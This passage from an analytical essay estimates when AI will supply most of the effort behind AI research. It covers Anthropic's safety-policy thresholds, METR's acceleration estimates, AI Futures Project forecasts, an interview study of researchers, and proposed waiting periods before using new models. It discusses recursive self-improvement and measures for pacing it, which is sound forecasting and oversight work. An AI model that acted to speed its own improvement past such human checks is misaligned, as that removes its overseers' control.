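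The policy also gives an example that makes the threshold look quite demanding. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year, so AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic research to double the overall pace.

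In the August Risk Report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic calls the doubling in the pace of progress a potential early warning. It is most concerned about a self-reinforcing acceleration that produces gains of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold in one year. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, an 81-fold gain is twice the usual pace, a thousandfold gain is about 3.1 times, and a ten-billionfold gain is about 10.5 times. The lower end of Anthropic's range isn't far above the doubling threshold, so a late warning could leave little time to respond.

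Anthropic also tests the other condition, that AI could replace its researchers. It gives models a snapshot of its code, logs and messages from a past date and asks them to find the cause of a problem that its engineers later solved. Mythos Preview found the cause in 54.8% of cases, Mythos 5 in 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 in 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%. The test is useful evidence about replacement, but as METR pointed out, progress could accelerate long before AI can replace researchers.

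### What "not twice" means for the crossover

If the contributions of people and AI add up, a speed-up below 2 gives AI less than half of the credit. Anthropic gave no figure for "significantly faster", but a speed-up of 1.3 would give AI 23%, and 1.9 would give it 47%. If the August judgement about research speed is right, Anthropic's AI had not passed the crossover by this measure. The main exception is if AI is doing a lot of work that people could easily have done themselves, in which case requiring a doubling of speed is too strict a test.

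The safety threshold differs in that it covers progress from compute as well as from research. The table uses the policy's example, in which compute triples every year and people's contribution stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Overall pace | AI's share of algorithmic progress | AI's share of all progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Normal | 0% | 0% |
| Ninefold | 1.5 times normal | 50% | 33% |
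| 27-fold | Twice normal | 67% | 50% |

If we count only algorithmic research, which is closer to Bostrom's idea of design effort than spending on chips is, an AI in the second row would be exactly at the crossover. Anthropic would be only halfway to its safety threshold. If the overall pace were between 1.5 and 2 times normal, AI would be supplying most of the algorithmic progress, but Anthropic could still correctly report that overall progress had not doubled.

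Anthropic's August statement about the speed of research is evidence that AI was supplying less than half of the progress. Its September statement that the pace of AI progress had not doubled in a sustained way is weaker evidence, because under the policy's definition AI could already be contributing up to two-thirds of the improvement in algorithms. Publishing a separate figure for how much AI speeds up algorithmic research would remove much of this uncertainty.

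The timing also limits what either statement can rule out. The August report covered Anthropic's models and actions up to July 15, and its indicators already lagged behind events. If AI's contribution passed half in the summer of 2026, Anthropic might need several more months of results, and perhaps another generation of models, to distinguish the change from a series of good releases.

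## Estimating when the crossover will come

To estimate when the crossover will come, a forecaster needs to measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement now and how fast that contribution is growing. There is much less evidence about the growth than about the current level. The forecaster also has to choose a milestone, and published forecasts about AI research use several.

| Milestone | When it comes |
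|---|---|
| AI supplies half of the effort | This is the crossover, measured by total effort |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | At the crossover, if contributions add and the pace covers only research; later, if the pace also includes gains from compute |
| AI can do all of the research | After the crossover, perhaps by years |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Before the crossover, after it or never, depending on the strength of the feedback |

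Mixing these up can shift a date by years, as shown by a forecast from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when AI will automate coding. They take the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract 1, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at full automation. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would automate coding in May 2028.

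When AI doubles the speed of coding, its counterfactual share is half, meaning that half of the coding would not have been done in that time without it. On Kokotajlo's figures, AI reached that share 21 months before it could automate coding. Both dates are for coding only and don't apply to research as a whole.

### From a speed-up to a date

Suppose progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. If contributions add, AI's counterfactual share is 1 − 1/1.5, or one-third, and has to grow by half to reach 50%. This takes about 10.5 months if the share doubles every 18 months, as in Bostrom's dramatic scenario, and about 21 months if it doubles every 36.

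| Speed-up now | AI's share now | Months to half, if the share doubles every 18 months | If it doubles every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 20 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 10.5 | 21 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 5 | 10 |

Nobody has measured the doubling time, so these estimates are illustrations. The wait for the crossover depends just as much on the starting speed-up. Current methods can barely distinguish a speed-up of 1.3 from one of 1.7, but the wait is 20 months from the first and 5 months from the second.

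The extrapolation also assumes that AI's share keeps doubling, which can't last long because one doubling from 50% would take it to 100%. It may be better to extrapolate the ratio of AI's contribution to people's, which equals the speed-up minus 1 and has no upper limit. At a speed-up of 1.5 this ratio is 0.5, and the crossover comes when it reaches 1. If the ratio doubles every 18 months, the crossover is 18 months away, rather than the 10.5 months given by extrapolating the share.

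People's effort may grow too. If AI's contribution doubles every 18 months and people's doubles every 36, the ratio of AI's contribution to people's doubles only every 36 months. Growth in AI's contribution could also stall once the remaining work is mostly the kind AI does badly, such as choosing research directions, or once experiments run short of compute. A much better model could bring the crossover forward by months. If people and AI depend heavily on each other, AI could double the pace of progress without passing the crossover.

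### The newest measurement

In August and September, Anthropic indicated that its speed-up was below 2 but gave no exact figure. In November, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This multiplier compares the overall pace of AI progress with the historical pace, counting only the acceleration that AI causes, so it is very different from the extra output of each employee.

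In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labour must speed up to double the overall pace of AI progress. If compute grows as usual, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's part in this. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour, and Cotra's rough guess for the labour speed-up needed today is 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

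A multiplier of 1.7 gives AI a counterfactual share of 41%, if progress without AI would still match the historical pace. Applying the same 80% to METR's whole range gives shares from about 20% to 60%. These are shares of all progress, including gains from compute. If compute and algorithms normally contribute equally, as in the example in Anthropic's safety policy, AI would be supplying about 58% of the progress in algorithms. Anthropic passed the crossover before November 2026 if only progress in algorithms counts, but it is still a few months short if all progress counts.

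The growth rate is harder to estimate. One forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that the acceleration due to AI was a factor of 1.2 in May. On that assumption, the ratio of AI's contribution to people's rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months, and would reach 1 around the end of the year. If the true acceleration in November was 1.4 rather than 1.7, the same method puts the crossover in July 2027. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

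### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Lifland and colleagues focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. They define it as roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

This milestone is close to the best test of whether AI has overtaken people, which is to compare what each would achieve alone. It is stricter than Bostrom's inequality in one way, since few companies employ the world's best researchers, and looser in another, since it leaves out chip designers and other outside help. A forecast of it is therefore a better guide to the crossover than a forecast of automated coding.

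In November, all of the project's forecasters expected the milestone to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
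| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up later research. A doubling due to AI would presumably come before any of these dates, since AI already accounts for a factor of 1.7.

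The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on figures from the same company. The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027.

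METR's estimate surprised the forecasters badly. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They responded by looking for faults in their model, which is reasonable, but METR's figure could also be too high, in which case the new dates are too early.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), the predicted date moves furthest into the future if software improvements become harder to find faster than assumed, or if automation spreads more slowly than assumed as AI improves. The note also describes the measurement of algorithmic progress as highly uncertain. Its milestone of 99% automation is far beyond the crossover, so AI could supply half of the effort years before 2032 without contradicting the forecast.

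In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company goal, and OpenAI gave no probability of meeting it. OpenAI will also decide whether the goal has been met.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 AI researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found the researchers through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Of the 25, eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

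Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Their predictions about what happens after that differed.

The interviewers also asked what would signal a rapid acceleration or change a participant's mind. Participants mentioned coding most often, and one professor's threshold was 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Others wanted a demonstration, such as an AI training a seven-billion-parameter model with almost no help. One participant would look for AI that made researchers ten times as productive, about the gain Cotra inferred for Anthropic a year later.

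A researcher at a frontier company suggested that AI might need another five doublings in task length to complete 40-hour software tasks. At four months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until roughly spring 2027. But the ability to complete such tasks doesn't show what share of the research AI does.

People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said their work inside the companies had let them see sceptical arguments fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, which also need to impress investors. Factors other than the evidence may therefore influence both groups' views.

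The study is more useful for its arguments than for its counts of how many participants held each view. Only 14% of the people invited took part, many of them through personal contacts, and only one author developed the categories for the answers. The interviews also predate the models behind METR's estimate. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use. If they are right, the crossover could happen well before outsiders have evidence of it.

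### Reasons to expect a long wait

Even the AI Futures Project's forecasters allowed for long delays. In August, Brendan Halstead gave a 10% chance that automated coding would arrive after January 2050, and Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Their November forecasts are much earlier, but the August ones show how unsure they were about the remaining obstacles.

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed most often cited compute as a reason for doubt, with 11 mentioning it as a possible limit. Five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, which makes it hard to train an AI to produce one. Two others thought AI could easily generate ideas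 but would struggle to reject the bad ones.

Genewein and colleagues think AI could reach the natural limits of current methods by the end of the decade. They expect any runaway growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows at what level. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that power, capital and the growth of the wider economy could limit compute. They also suggest that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI even if it became technically capable enough.

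Most of these arguments are against full automation or explosive growth, and they are weaker against the crossover. Someone who thinks limited compute will prevent explosive growth can still expect AI to supply 60% of the effort behind slow progress. Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The crossover might never come if people's effort keeps growing as fast as AI's, or if the law requires people to do much of the work. A forecast that it will never come is easier to defend under Bostrom's strict condition, because people would only have to keep the lead in one significant dimension, such as choosing research directions.

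### How far companies can choose the date

Bostrom's inequality counts the effort that AI actually supplies, so a company can delay the crossover by leaving a capable model unused. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small step of this kind. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents this and other measures as first steps towards the industry-wide rules he wants, which would include a 60- to 90-day wait.

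Suppose people supply 50 units of effort, the previous model supplies 40 and the new one could supply 55. Until the new model is put to use, AI supplies 44% of the effort. AI's share then jumps to 52%, although the new model's abilities haven't changed.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much such waits would delay later milestones, assuming they apply throughout the takeoff. The figures are medians of wide distributions.

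| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model for superintelligence and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They are longer than the wait itself because an AI model that starts helping late also delays its successors.

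Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod. The rods in Fermi's pile lowered the reproduction number, but a waiting period would only slow the loop, so a loop strong enough to amplify improvements would still do so.

Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland's model implies that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues during the delay and the company can use what it learns when the run starts. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They can both be right, because a company may lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives.

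Critics want far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14 days are so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and an international agreement to slow down. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

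Companies could also tie the pace to safety instead of fixed dates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company commit not to cross a capability limit until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. The date of the crossover would then depend partly on progress in safety research, which none of the extrapolations include.

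Slowing down doesn't always postpone the crossover. According to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would raise the AI's share of the work on its own capabilities, even though the total amount of work would fall.
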